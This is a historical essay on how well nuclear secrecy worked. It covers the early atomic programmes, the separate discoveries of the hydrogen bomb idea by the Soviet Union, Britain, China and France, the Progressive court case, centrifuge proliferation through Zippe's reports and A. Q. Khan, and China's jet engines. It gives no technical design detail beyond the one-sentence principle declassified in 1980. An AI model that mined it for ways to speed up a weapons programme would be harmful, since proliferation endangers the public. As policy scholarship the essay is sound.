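The comparison is weak evidence. Every country in the table had to produce its own uranium-235 or plutonium, so the dates do not show how long the weapon alone took. Most of them had far less money and industry than the wartime United States, and some were in less of a hurry. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept all this and decline to say how many months or years a design takes. The starting dates are also partly a matter of convention. If the Soviet programme began with Stalin's order of September 1942 rather than in 1945, it took seven years instead of four.

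The table doesn't show much benefit from personal contact, either. Britain was the only country known to have employed people from an earlier weapons team, and it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. On a simple version of the tacit knowledge argument, Britain should have been faster, although a comparison of two countries with such different resources can't refute the argument. The first tests abroad are harder to reconcile with it. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, they all succeeded, while Livermore, with full access to Los Alamos's files, did not have a successful test until March 1955. But Livermore was trying out new ideas, and the other countries were mostly building conservative designs. So a lack of inherited skill may do more to limit what a country can build well than to stop it from building a bomb at all.

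Pakistan comes closer to a fair test. American officials said that China had given it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked. According to press reports that Dennis treats with some caution, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs, which would have removed the usual wait for material. Pakistan still reportedly needed several years to master implosion. If these reports are true, they are good evidence that a country with a proven design still has years of work to do. It is less clear that Pakistan lacked tacit knowledge. It may have lacked ordinary engineering knowledge that a textbook or a foreign supplier could have provided.

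Iraq resembled the Nth country that Livermore had imagined. From the mid-1970s it spent heavily, searched the open literature thoroughly, and bought computer programs and precision machines from Western companies. International inspectors dismantled the programme after the Gulf War of 1991 and found at least five bomb designs, none of them final. A leading American designer judged them all primitive, though each was better than the one before. Livermore's three novices had apparently done better in three years, but they had designed a bomb that only an aircraft or a lorry could carry, whereas Iraq probably wanted one that would fit on a Scud missile, and it also had to make the parts. The unfinished design did not delay an Iraqi bomb, because Israel had bombed the reactor that might have supplied plutonium, and Iraq's attempts to enrich uranium never reached the necessary scale.

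Engineers can also acquire the skill in civilian nuclear power, where they learn to handle and machine the metals used in weapons and to predict how neutrons behave in them. Physics Today reports that nearly every successful weapons programme relied on its own citizens and sent some of them abroad to train, often for peaceful work. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. A government that closely guards its weapons designers may therefore still be teaching much of the craft to foreign students of reactor engineering.

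Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will cause more early failures, raise the cost and add time. This record doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

### Britain after 1946

Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of them in central roles. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended American cooperation. When the British bomb project began in 1947, its leaders decided to copy the American plutonium bomb, and Britain set off its first atomic explosion in October 1952.

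The British scientists had left their written records at Los Alamos, as the wartime agreement required, so they compiled a working manual from memory. Fuchs was the most useful contributor. He remembered the work exceptionally well because he had been collecting the same information for Moscow, and he was the only one who had taken papers home. Together, the scientists could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly.

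The British team knew less about how to make the components. Nobody in the group had worked in every part of Los Alamos, and their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was "sketchy". None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. They had to repeat experiments whose numerical results were already in American files. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly however they made them, and they eventually filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 planners had expected all of Britain's atomic research, including reactors, to need fewer than 400 people. By the start of 1952 it employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

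The American cut-off caused only some of this extra work. It clearly caused the repeated experiments, because an American colleague could have sent the numbers, and it probably caused the work on the crucibles too. But the project's leader, William Penney, also changed the central part of the design in September 1950, and the team changed it again in 1951. Dennis suggests that the British had trouble assembling the bomb in flight, which he describes as an American wartime practice. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, however, the Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground. They write that the British thought it unsafe to take off with a complete weapon, and then worried that theirs might go critical during assembly in the air. On this account, a British safety requirement led to the redesign, and American help would have spared the British only part of that work.

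Britain was also short of people and plant. Other government organisations had different priorities and resisted releasing skilled staff, and the country had less to spend on producing plutonium than the United States. The American bomb took three years and the British one five. Even on the generous assumption that Britain would have matched the American pace with full American help, despite its smaller economy, the cut-off delayed the British bomb by at most two years, and the shortages must account for some of that delay.

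The last year of the project suggests that the delay was smaller. The government had set 1952 as the target, and the team met it in what MacKenzie and Spinardi call a frantic race. Parts of the design, the firing circuit and the supply of plutonium were all still unsettled late in the project. When the weapon and its material are both barely ready, help with only one of them saves little time. If the Americans had answered every question about the bomb but withheld their plutonium and reactor experience, Britain would probably have tested a few months earlier at best, with a much smaller staff and less overtime. Help with plutonium production might have saved more time, but only if the weapon had also been ready sooner.

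## Five separate routes to the hydrogen bomb

Atomic bomb programmes had to wait for uranium or plutonium, so it is hard to tell how much secrecy about the design slowed a rival. The hydrogen bomb offers a cleaner comparison. American physicists found its central idea in early 1951 and their government kept it secret, yet the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France all came to use it. All four had atomic bombs before they tested a hydrogen bomb, so they already had weapons laboratories, experienced designers and some fissile material. The main thing they lacked was the central idea, which can be stated in one sentence.

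The comparison is imperfect because a country also needs fusion fuel and good computers, and because American tests soon showed everyone that a hydrogen bomb was possible. It is still useful because we know when the secret began and many capable countries tried to discover it, which is a rare combination.

### What the Americans found in 1951

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy than splitting heavy ones. Until 1950 Edward Teller's design, later called the Classical Super, relied on heat. An atomic bomb would ignite one end of a tube of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the burning would spread along it. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 to describe how this plan failed. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that ignition would need enormous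 amounts of tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen, and that the fuel would probably lose heat faster than it produced it.

In early 1951 Ulam proposed using an atomic bomb to compress a separate fusion charge. Teller then proposed compressing it with the bomb's radiation rather than its shock wave. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) calls the first idea staging and the second radiation implosion. The first test, code-named Mike, released the energy of more than ten million tons of TNT in November 1952. The device weighed about 80 tons with its refrigeration equipment, so it was not yet a weapon.

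How long secrecy could protect this idea depended on how likely other people were to think of it. Bethe thought it very unlikely. He attributed the discovery to a series of accidents, and wrote in 1952 that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had taken a similar course. Richard Garwin, who helped design the Mike device, said that Teller had thought of "something everyone should have known". *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick, 2026) quotes this remark in a review of who deserves the credit. Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, takes a position between these in *Thermonuclear Milestones*. He thinks that most of the necessary ideas existed early in both countries, but that physicists needed several years of hard calculation before they could use them.

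### Five intervals

*The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) compares how long each country took to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb. The table uses the paper's dates except for the Soviet and Chinese hydrogen bombs.

| Country | First fission test | First multi-stage thermonuclear test | Interval | Lag behind the United States |
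|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7 years 4 months | – |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 years 1 month |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 15 May 1957 | 4 years 7 months | 4 years 6 months |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 28 December 1966 | 2 years 2 months | 14 years 2 months |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15 years 10 months |

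Three of the hydrogen bomb dates are open to argument. Billaud and Journé count a Soviet test of August 1953, which would shorten the Soviet interval to four years, but that bomb had only one stage. The British device of May 1957 had two stages but yielded well under a megaton (a million tons of TNT), and Britain did not exceed a megaton with a two-stage bomb until November. British newspapers also reported a second hydrogen bomb test on 31 May 1957, but according to *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* in the London Review of Books, it was probably just a large atomic bomb. The Chinese date comes from Zhang's *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (2024). China's first full-yield test, of 3.3 megatons, followed in June 1967.

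The intervals differ so much mainly because the countries began serious work at different points. President Truman did not order a hydrogen bomb until January 1950, four and a half years after the first American atomic test. The French government didn't make one a priority until 1966. By contrast, Zhang says China launched its hydrogen bomb research less than seven years before its test of June 1967, so the research was under way well before China had an atomic bomb.

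Countries took about the same time to test the idea once they had it. The Americans took 20 months from Teller and Ulam's report of March 1951, the Soviets took 22 months from their first known memo on the subject, and the French took 16 months. Most of the variation therefore comes from the time before they had the idea, when some countries were searching hard and others were barely searching.

Each of these intervals is a rough upper limit on the delay that secrecy could have caused. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so China could not have tested one before October 1964 even if the Americans had published everything in 1951. Secrecy about the hydrogen bomb could therefore have delayed China by about two years at most, although China finished 14 years after the United States. By the same reasoning, the limit is about four and a half years for Britain and eight and a half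 for France.

Historians know little about how China found the idea. Its physicists searched foreign newspapers for any detail of the hydrogen bomb. Bethe said he could not explain their speed. The Chinese government kept even the name of Yu Min, a leading designer, secret until 1998, according to Caixin Global's *China's 'Father of the H-Bomb' Dies at 93* (2019).

### What Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

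Before either country had tested a hydrogen bomb, Americans began to argue about how the Soviets might get one. Klaus Fuchs attended a conference on the Classical Super at Los Alamos in April 1946. The next month he and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a patent on a design that used a form of radiation implosion, and in June he returned to Britain. In 1952 Bethe argued that the American plans of 1946 had been wrong on every important point, so a Soviet programme based on them "must have led to the same failure". Teller replied that the successful design was much closer to the work of 1946 than Bethe admitted.

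Both men had a political stake in whether Fuchs had helped the Soviets. If he had given them a good start, Robert Oppenheimer and others who had opposed a crash programme had wasted an American lead. If the design he gave them was useless, Oppenheimer had been right to be sceptical of it.

Russian records partly support each of them. Fuchs told the FBI that he had not passed on radiation implosion, but Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that he had. The Soviet intelligence officer Vladimir Barkovsky said he collected the papers from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948, and he showed sketches of the patent at a Russian conference in 1996. The Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer, who was in the audience, describes the talk in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2018). However, the Soviet physicists who read the papers did not see how important radiation implosion was.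 They kept working on the Tube, their version of the Classical Super, until early 1954, which is roughly the failure Bethe had predicted.

Fuchs's report kept one group of Soviet theorists busy with a design that didn't work. But Soviet leaders also took the report as proof of a large American effort and set up a second team of theorists, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov. That team's work probably led to a design that worked.

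The best reason to doubt that Fuchs supplied the two-stage idea itself is that Los Alamos had the same patent, yet nobody there combined radiation implosion with a separate fusion stage for almost five years. Goncharov suggests that Soviet physicists went back to Fuchs's report after the American test of 1 March 1954, which was about 40 times as powerful as their own best bomb. But *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, a Scientific American article by a biographer of Sakharov, finds no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project noticed this difference in power at the time.

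### The fallout hypothesis

Hirsch and Mathews proposed that the Americans had given the secret away themselves through the debris from the Mike test. A hydrogen bomb exposes nearby heavy atoms to so many neutrons that some become elements not found in nature. Scientists can tell from the extent of this change that the fuel was strongly compressed, and winds carry the debris around the world. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that compression was "the key to the whole business". He also thought that the three years between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955 were about what competent scientists would need to analyse the debris and build a bomb.

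De Geer (1991) notes in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* that people had long suspected that debris from a test could reveal the idea behind the bomb. Oppenheimer and the science adviser Vannevar Bush had wanted to postpone the Mike test, and both said later that the Soviets stood to learn from it. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, thought that without the test the Soviet bomb would very probably have come "very much later". American scientists published some of the evidence. They announced two new elements found in the debris, and in 1959 a physicist suggested in an open journal that the fuel had been compressed.

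All this shows that the Soviets could have learned the idea from fallout. Hirsch and Mathews acknowledge that they do not know whether this happened, and later evidence suggests that it didn't. Holloway cites evidence from Goncharov that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. If they had found signs of compression in its debris, they would hardly have spent another year on the Tube. Wellerstein and Geist also cite a Soviet document showing that, even after developing a two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were not sure whether American bombs worked the same way.

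A Russian physics journal translated Hirsch and Mathews's article in 1991. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov responded with their own history, *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996). Yulii Khariton, who had run the Soviet weapons laboratory, insisted that the hydrogen bomb was a Soviet invention. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he also admitted that the first Soviet atomic bomb was a copy, which makes him a better witness than most.

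The evidence that fallout gave away the design is stronger for Britain. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the Soviet test of 1955. The Americans had given them samples to get a second opinion. But in January 1955, ten months before that test, Winston Churchill wrote to President Eisenhower that British experts were confident they had the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The experts may have been mistaken or had another design in mind, in which case they might still have learned the right one from the debris. Chadwick counts Britain among the countries that made comparable progress independently.

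### The layer cake and the later spy

Wellerstein and Geist trace the Soviet idea to a bomb that American experts used to dismiss as a dead end. Sakharov invented this bomb, the Sloika (named after a layered pastry), in 1948. It surrounded a uranium core with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium, and chemical explosives compressed the whole assembly. The device tested in August 1953 fit in a casing that an aircraft could carry and exploded with the force of 400,000 tons of TNT, 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb.

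The designers hoped to raise the Sloika's yield to several megatons, but chemical explosives couldn't compress it hard enough. An atomic bomb could provide the necessary compression, and in January 1954 Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich, who led the Tube team, wrote a short memo about using one to implode a Sloika. Their sketch shows an atomic bomb at one end of a box and what looks like a Sloika at the other. Wellerstein and Geist think that the Sloika, simplified and without its chemical explosives, became the second stage of the new weapon.

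Sakharov had suggested compressing the Sloika with an extra atomic charge as early as January 1949, two years before Ulam's proposal. He still needed a way to compress it evenly from all sides, which radiation provides. Fuchs's report had contained the idea of using radiation since 1948, but the Scientific American article argues that Sakharov had no access to it. The article suggests that he worked out the use of radiation for himself by May 1954, and that Zeldovich then recognised it as something he had once read without appreciating its importance. If so, secrecy inside the Soviet project may have delayed the combination of the two ideas by five years.

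De Geer thinks Sakharov's attachment to the Sloika delayed the Soviet breakthrough, much as Teller's attachment to the Classical Super delayed the American one. This is compatible with Wellerstein and Geist's account, since work on the Sloika could have occupied Soviet designers for years and still helped them find the answer.

Their account is weakest for the spring of 1954, because no available document covers the months between the January memo and the finished idea, and the participants' recollections disagree. In his memoirs, Sakharov firmly credits himself and a colleague with the two earlier ideas behind the Sloika, but describes the third idea as one that several people apparently had at once. Lev Feoktistov, a member of Zeldovich's team, thought it came too suddenly to be wholly Soviet. He remembered no drawings or data from abroad, but believed a few words from a well-placed spy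 would have been enough.

Thomas Reed, who had designed weapons under Teller, argues that there was such a spy in 1954, since Fuchs's information had not inspired the Americans either. Nobody has named this person or found a document that mentions one. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Soviet security services never claimed credit for the bomb, although they would have liked to because it would have discredited Sakharov, who became the country's best-known dissident. The Soviet scientists' uncertainty about how American bombs worked also counts against a spy, although a hint of a few words might not have resolved it.

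The Sloika is the best-supported explanation, but it explains the separate stages better than the use of radiation. On any of these accounts, the American secret lasted about three years, from March 1951 to the spring of 1954. If Soviet physicists found the idea themselves, publishing it in 1951 would have saved them at most three years. The military loss was smaller because they had the Sloika from August 1953.

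Information may also have passed from the Soviet Union to the United States. Arnold Kramish, who handled intelligence on the Soviet programme for the Atomic Energy Commission, told De Geer that shortly before Ulam had his idea, he had given Ulam a report of Soviet experiments on compressing fusion fuel with magnetic fields. Kramish believed that the report inspired the idea. This is one man's recollection, reported second-hand, but it does not fit well with the usual picture of secrets leaking from a leader to a follower.

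### Why France took eight and a half years

Of the four countries, France is the most likely to have lost much time because it lacked the idea. It had capable physicists, powerful American computers and a successful atomic test in 1960. Pierre Billaud directed the weapons design centre at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966, and he and Journé base their history on his recollections.

Billaud's team knew that hydrogen bombs worked and what fuel they used. From tips and from magazines such as *Aviation Week*, they also knew roughly how large, heavy and powerful the American bombs at NATO bases were, but they couldn't work out the design from these facts. Like designers elsewhere, according to Billaud, they began by putting the fusion fuel next to the fission bomb, and it did not occur to them to separate the two. By the end of 1965 their simulations had shown that the fuel needed strong compression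 before it was heated, but they had no idea how to achieve it. Billaud regretted that France, unlike the other nuclear powers, had not learned to analyse foreign fallout.

The French state, meanwhile, was making little effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The Defence Ministry refused every request for funding, partly because the war in Algeria was expensive, and asked for large fission warheads instead. President de Gaulle confirmed that choice in 1963. He changed his mind when he realised that China might get a hydrogen bomb first, and in January 1966 he told his research minister that France must test one by 1968. Under the pressure that followed, Billaud lost his post to a physicist with little nuclear experience.

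In early April 1967 Michel Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, thought of using radiation to carry energy from a fission bomb to a separate fusion stage. He described it in a note so short and modest that he didn't classify it, and almost nobody followed it up. Billaud admits that he too was unenthusiastic. In early September a meeting of about twenty scientists reviewed the whole problem, and the research director put Carayol's design on the test programme for the following summer, along with two others that would have worked badly.

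The British hint came two weeks later. Sir William Cook, who had directed British hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s, had been approaching the French military attaché in London at embassy parties and had told him the French should look for something simpler. On 19 September the attaché brought brief technical information from Cook to Paris. A deputy director immediately recognised Carayol's design in it, and within two days the laboratory had reorganised its programme around that design. Cook had in effect confirmed a correct guess, as the American visitor to Kistemaker's calutron did. Billaud thinks that without Carayol's note, the French would have had trouble understanding the information and might have suspected a trick.

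Billaud estimates that the hint from London saved one or two months, because calculations would soon have shown that the other designs were inefficient. He is not a neutral judge, since a larger figure would take credit away from French physicists, including him. But the decision to test Carayol's design did come before the hint. There may have been further contact with Cook, since Billaud received an unexplained order to add a component when the devices were already at the test site. He says the component did not improve his device.

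Billaud and Journé think that Cook had official approval, and that Britain hoped to soften de Gaulle's opposition to its joining the Common Market. *France was offered deal on Polaris to remove EEC veto* (Macintyre, 1994) reports that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had already held out nuclear cooperation for the same purpose in January 1963. But the Foreign Secretary publicly rejected exchanging weapons information with France (Hansard, 1966). The evidence for a bargain is what French participants told Billaud. If there was one, it failed, because de Gaulle turned Britain down again in late 1967 (Craig, *The United Kingdom, an Integrating Europe, and the NPT Negotiations*).

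In 1967 the research minister brought in the physicist Robert Dautray to rescue the project. Dautray's *Memoirs* (2007) claims that he was the father of the French bomb, but Billaud says that he sat silently through the decisive meetings and later served as the contact with Cook. Their dispute over credit doesn't change the dates.

After de Gaulle's order, French scientists took 15 months to find the idea and 16 more to test it. If the idea had been published, they could have skipped most of the first 15 months, so secrecy probably delayed the French bomb by about a year. The delay might have been longer, because the ministry could have found the money in the early 1960s if its physicists had been able to explain how a hydrogen bomb worked and when they could deliver one. Billaud blames the government. He thinks clear orders and enough money after 1960 would have produced the bomb much earlier,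 even with the Americans keeping the idea secret.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the American journalist Howard Morland worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb, which Billaud's team had failed to do from public facts. Morland, a former Air Force pilot with little scientific training and no security clearance, wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. He read encyclopedia articles and government publications, toured weapons factories and interviewed people who worked in the industry. After about six months he concluded that radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate fusion stage. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, prepared to print his article, *The H-Bomb Secret*.

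The Department of Energy obtained a draft and offered to rewrite the sensitive parts. When the editors refused, the government went to court in March 1979. It argued that the article contained Restricted Data, which the law treats as secret no matter who produces it. It said Morland's use of public sources made no difference because nobody had put the facts together in public before. Bethe stated in an affidavit for the government that the open literature did not reveal the concepts in the manuscript. The magazine replied that anybody could repeat Morland's work, and that the First Amendment did not allow the government to block publication.

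Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He also noted that only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first test, which seemed to show that the information was hard to get. That inference is weak, because a country can't use the idea without an atomic bomb, and by 1979 India was the only other country that had openly tested a nuclear device. His concern about blind alleys was more reasonable, since France had spent most of 1966 on an approach that led nowhere.

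By suing, the government revealed to readers around the world that Morland was roughly right. In May a researcher for the magazine's side found a Livermore report with far more technical detail on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Warren still kept the injunction in place. Then Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described similar ideas in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. One in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it on 16 September. The government moved to drop its case the next day because the injunction no longer protected a secret. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue and a correction in December, since he had got part of the design wrong.

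Morland's six months of work drew on nearly three decades of accumulated hints, including an encyclopedia article by Teller. The French had fewer hints in 1965 and missed the answer, so Morland's work doesn't show that the secret had been worthless since 1951. The officials who released each fact could reasonably have thought it harmless by itself. Once enough of these facts were public, the law couldn't stop a foreign laboratory from working out the answer in private, although it could still stop a journalist from announcing it.

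In September 1980 the Department of Energy declassified a one-sentence description of the idea, quoted by Hirsch and Mathews: radiation from a fission explosive can compress and ignite a physically separate component containing the fusion fuel. The technical details were still classified in January 2026, according to Chadwick, an associate director at Los Alamos.

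## Manufacturing skill: uranium centrifuges and jet engines

Capable laboratories found the central idea of the hydrogen bomb within a few years of seriously looking for it. A 1970 Defense Science Board task force expected secrecy to protect drawings and manufacturing techniques better than ideas. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and military jet engines are good tests of this because the physics of both is public. About twenty countries have built or acquired centrifuges, but China, with more money and engineers than most of them, spent decades trying to make a good fighter engine.

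### A prisoner's memory and the 1960 agreement

The Manhattan Project initially favoured the centrifuge, which in 1941 received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion (Wellerstein 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). All the work went to Jesse Beams's laboratory at the University of Virginia. He couldn't make the machines reliable, and the project dropped them in 1944.

The Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on uranium centrifuges, and by 1953 they and their Soviet colleagues had one that ran well. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the Americans could have built it during the war, since the improvements used engineering that predated the Manhattan Project. If he is right, the Americans fell behind because their only centrifuge laboratory missed those improvements, and Soviet secrecy played no part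 until at least 1953.

The Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe and other prisoners went home in 1956 and remembered the design. Kemp describes what followed in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), a collection on nuclear power and weapons. Within about a year, American intelligence had interviewed one of the former prisoners, West Germany had hired two, and Dutch engineers had learned the basic ideas from one of them at a conference. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission brought Zippe to Virginia to rebuild the Soviet machine. The commission considered its own centrifuge research secret but released Zippe's reports to the public, partly because it doubted the Soviet design and partly because classifying a foreigner's work was inconvenient.

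American officials had been wary of centrifuges before this. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three low-capacity machines from a firm in occupied West Germany, and the occupation authorities stopped the sale. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, uses declassified papers to describe this episode and the larger effort in 1960. In February of that year Union Carbide, a government contractor, estimated that Germany or Sweden would need about five years to make weapons uranium with centrifuges, Israel or Brazil six and a half, and Cuba or Egypt eight. Cuba and Egypt would also need an industrial country's help. John McCone, the commission's chairman, thought that controlling the technology might be almost impossible but was "worth trying".

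The United States therefore asked Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany to classify their research. British experts pointed out that enough was already public for a country to build inefficient centrifuges that could still make bomb material. The Germans worried that secret research would look like a weapons programme, so they insisted on confidential talks. Details leaked to a trade publication, and by October 1960 the story was on the front page of the *New York Times*, so the effort to hide the centrifuge had made it better known. West Germany still announced that it would classify the work, and the Dutch followed in early 1961.

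According to Quist's handbook, *Security Classification of Information*, such agreements were meant to prevent other countries from developing nuclear weapons "or at least to delay" them. The four governments could not withdraw Zippe's reports, so they could protect only what their engineers learned afterwards. The Americans guarded this later knowledge closely, and by late 1966 only 495 of them had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

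### Kemp's twenty countries

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to find out whether such controls work. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen of those countries, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News, *3 Questions*, 2014). He concluded that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, and that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help.

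After Zippe's reports appeared, programmes began in Israel and France (both around 1960), China (1961), Australia (1965), Sweden (1971), Italy and India (1972), Japan (1973) and Brazil (1979). Almost all of them started from the published reports. Of the twenty countries, 17 began with small, simple machines, and 14 developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. Most never went on to build a bomb. Kemp gives staff numbers for three programmes:

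| Programme | Technical staff | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1960 | No more than 15 | About 15 months |
| Britain, from 1960 | No more than 15 | About 15 months |
| Australia, from 1965 | 3 to 6 | Almost 6 years |
| Average of programmes with known dates | – | 25 months, give or take 11 |

The times run to a design ready for mass production, except that the Australian figure runs to a working group of linked machines.

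Kemp's examples are less independent than they look, because two of the fastest programmes had close contact with people who had already built the machine. Zippe had worked in Virginia in person, and the United States gave Britain the technology in 1960. This contact may have made them faster, as the argument about tacit knowledge would predict, but most of the difference in time between them and Australia probably comes from team size. Fifteen people working for 15 months put in at most about 19 person-years, while Australia's three to six people put in between 18 and 35 over almost six years, so Australia may also have needed more effort than the others.

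A more serious problem is that the average includes only countries that chose to develop centrifuges. Many of them had strong engineering industries, and a government that doubted its engineers may never have started. The average is therefore a poor guide to how long a weaker country would take. Kemp makes an exception for states that cannot run a research programme, and names Libya and possibly Iraq. A country with a finished design must still build and operate a plant before it can make a bomb. Union Carbide's estimates included those steps, so Kemp's shorter times don't show that the estimates were wrong.

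Even so, fourteen successes are hard to explain if secrecy or export controls were a strong barrier to basic centrifuges. The 1960 agreement came too late to test whether keeping the first good design secret would have worked. If the commission had classified Zippe's reports from the start, the countries that relied on them would have had to find another source or repeat the work. But West German and Dutch engineers already knew the main ideas by 1957, so they would have had to keep the secret too.

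### Khan's drawings and the controls on parts

In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together, and in 1971 their industrial partners founded a joint company, Urenco, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor. In 1975, according to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski, he stole design information and suppliers' names for Pakistan, and he became the best-known figure in the country's enrichment programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

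Burr holds that Khan's espionage thwarted the 1960 agreement. It plainly broke the secrecy, but it is less clear whether it brought the Pakistani bomb forward. Pakistan had a centrifuge programme before Khan's help arrived, and Kemp thinks Khan's drawings probably slowed it down. The drawings showed an advanced machine that was hard to make, and they lacked the manufacturing specifications from which the engineers could have seen how hard. The Pakistanis had to make so many compromises that their version performed worse than the simple machines other countries had developed for themselves.

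This would be a good example of how hard manufacturing skill is to steal. Khan got the drawings but not the skill needed to use them, and the drawings led Pakistan away from an easier design. However, Kemp's evidence includes statements by the programme's former head and its chief scientist, and Khan's fame might have given these colleagues a reason to play down his contribution. Kemp is also comparing what happened with an independent programme that Pakistan never completed.

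To copy an advanced centrifuge, Khan and his associates needed equipment that Pakistan could not make. They built secret networks to buy it abroad, and foreign governments could interfere with the purchases. In his chapter for Sokolski, Kemp writes that governments which had detected the Pakistani and Iranian programmes early used this knowledge to stifle procurement and delay the programmes, although neither country gave up. He doesn't estimate the delay. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he also accepts that controls help to limit the spread of higher-performance centrifuges, and that they added to the difficulties the Libyan and Iraqi governments already had.

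Defenders of export controls can therefore cite some of Kemp's own cases. He mainly argues that controls cannot prevent a determined state from getting centrifuges, but controls that fail to stop a state may still delay it by years. His evidence is strong against relying on controls alone, though it doesn't show that they were useless against states that depended on imports.

Iran shows how hard the delay is to measure. It began its programme around 1985 and announced in April 2006 that a pilot plant had enriched uranium. That took about 21 years, while Kemp's average for a working design is about two years. Over those years Iran fought a long war with Iraq, hid its work from inspectors, received poor equipment from Khan's network and suspended enrichment for a time while it negotiated with European governments. Controls on parts must have caused some delay, but no one can tell how much from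 the dates. Burr notes that experts also dispute whether Khan's supplies gave Iran a meaningful head start.

The controls had a different gap in Iraq, because customs officers look for machines and Iraq's centrifuge programme got help in person from experienced German engineers. Kemp counts Iraq and South Africa as the only countries whose foreign help was both sound and early enough to speed up their programmes. The Gulf War of 1991 ended the Iraqi programme before anyone could see how much time the engineers had saved.

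Kemp sees a further risk that closing the black market through stricter controls might push the next country toward a centrifuge programme that is harder to detect. Intelligence agencies discovered some of Khan's customers by watching him. A country that builds its own simple centrifuges has fewer such contacts for them to watch. The United States did not learn of the large Soviet centrifuge plants until 34 years after the first one opened.

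### Iraq and the old American papers

In the 1980s Iraq also built calutrons, Second World War enrichment machines that the United States had abandoned and whose design it had largely declassified. The Belfer Center's *Secrecy Versus Openness*, the proceedings of a November 1999 Harvard workshop, mentions Iraq's use of Manhattan Project technologies and documents as a reason to guard old information more strictly. Officials had made protecting such information a low priority during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was the main rival.

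The papers presumably saved Iraq some experiments, but too few to make much difference. Iraq worked on calutrons for most of the 1980s and was still far from having enough uranium for a bomb when the Gulf War began. During the Second World War, the United States took about two and a half years from starting construction to having enough uranium for a bomb, though it had vastly more money and also used two other enrichment methods.

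The workshop's participants disagreed about whether countries seeking a bomb search national archives or just recruit people and steal newer secrets. The government office that oversees classification had said agencies released over 300 million pages in 25 years, mostly without reading each one, and that it found no evidence of harm. That is only mildly reassuring, because a foreign engineer who finds a useful page has no reason to report it. One participant complained that intelligence agencies consistently failed to tell the Department of Energy what particular countries most needed to know. Officials deciding what to release therefore had to guess the answers to two of Quist's three questions.

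### Why China bought its engines

Any engineering student learns how a jet engine works. A compressor squeezes incoming air, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas drives a turbine that turns the compressor. Fighters use turbofans, in which the turbine also drives a large fan at the front. The hard part is making turbine blades that keep their shape for thousands of hours in gas hot enough to melt them, and making every blade equally well.

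China tried nearly every way of acquiring foreign aircraft technology. National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal*, written when China's J-20 stealth fighter was a new prototype, lists selected purchases, joint production, reverse engineering and foreign design help. These methods produced two fighters, the J-10 and the J-11B, that were roughly equal to those of advanced air forces but still used imported Russian turbofan engines.

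Buying a jet engine doesn't teach the buyer how to make one. An engineer can measure one of its blades and analyse the metal, but can't work out from the finished blade every step of its heating and cooling, or how many other blades the factory rejected.

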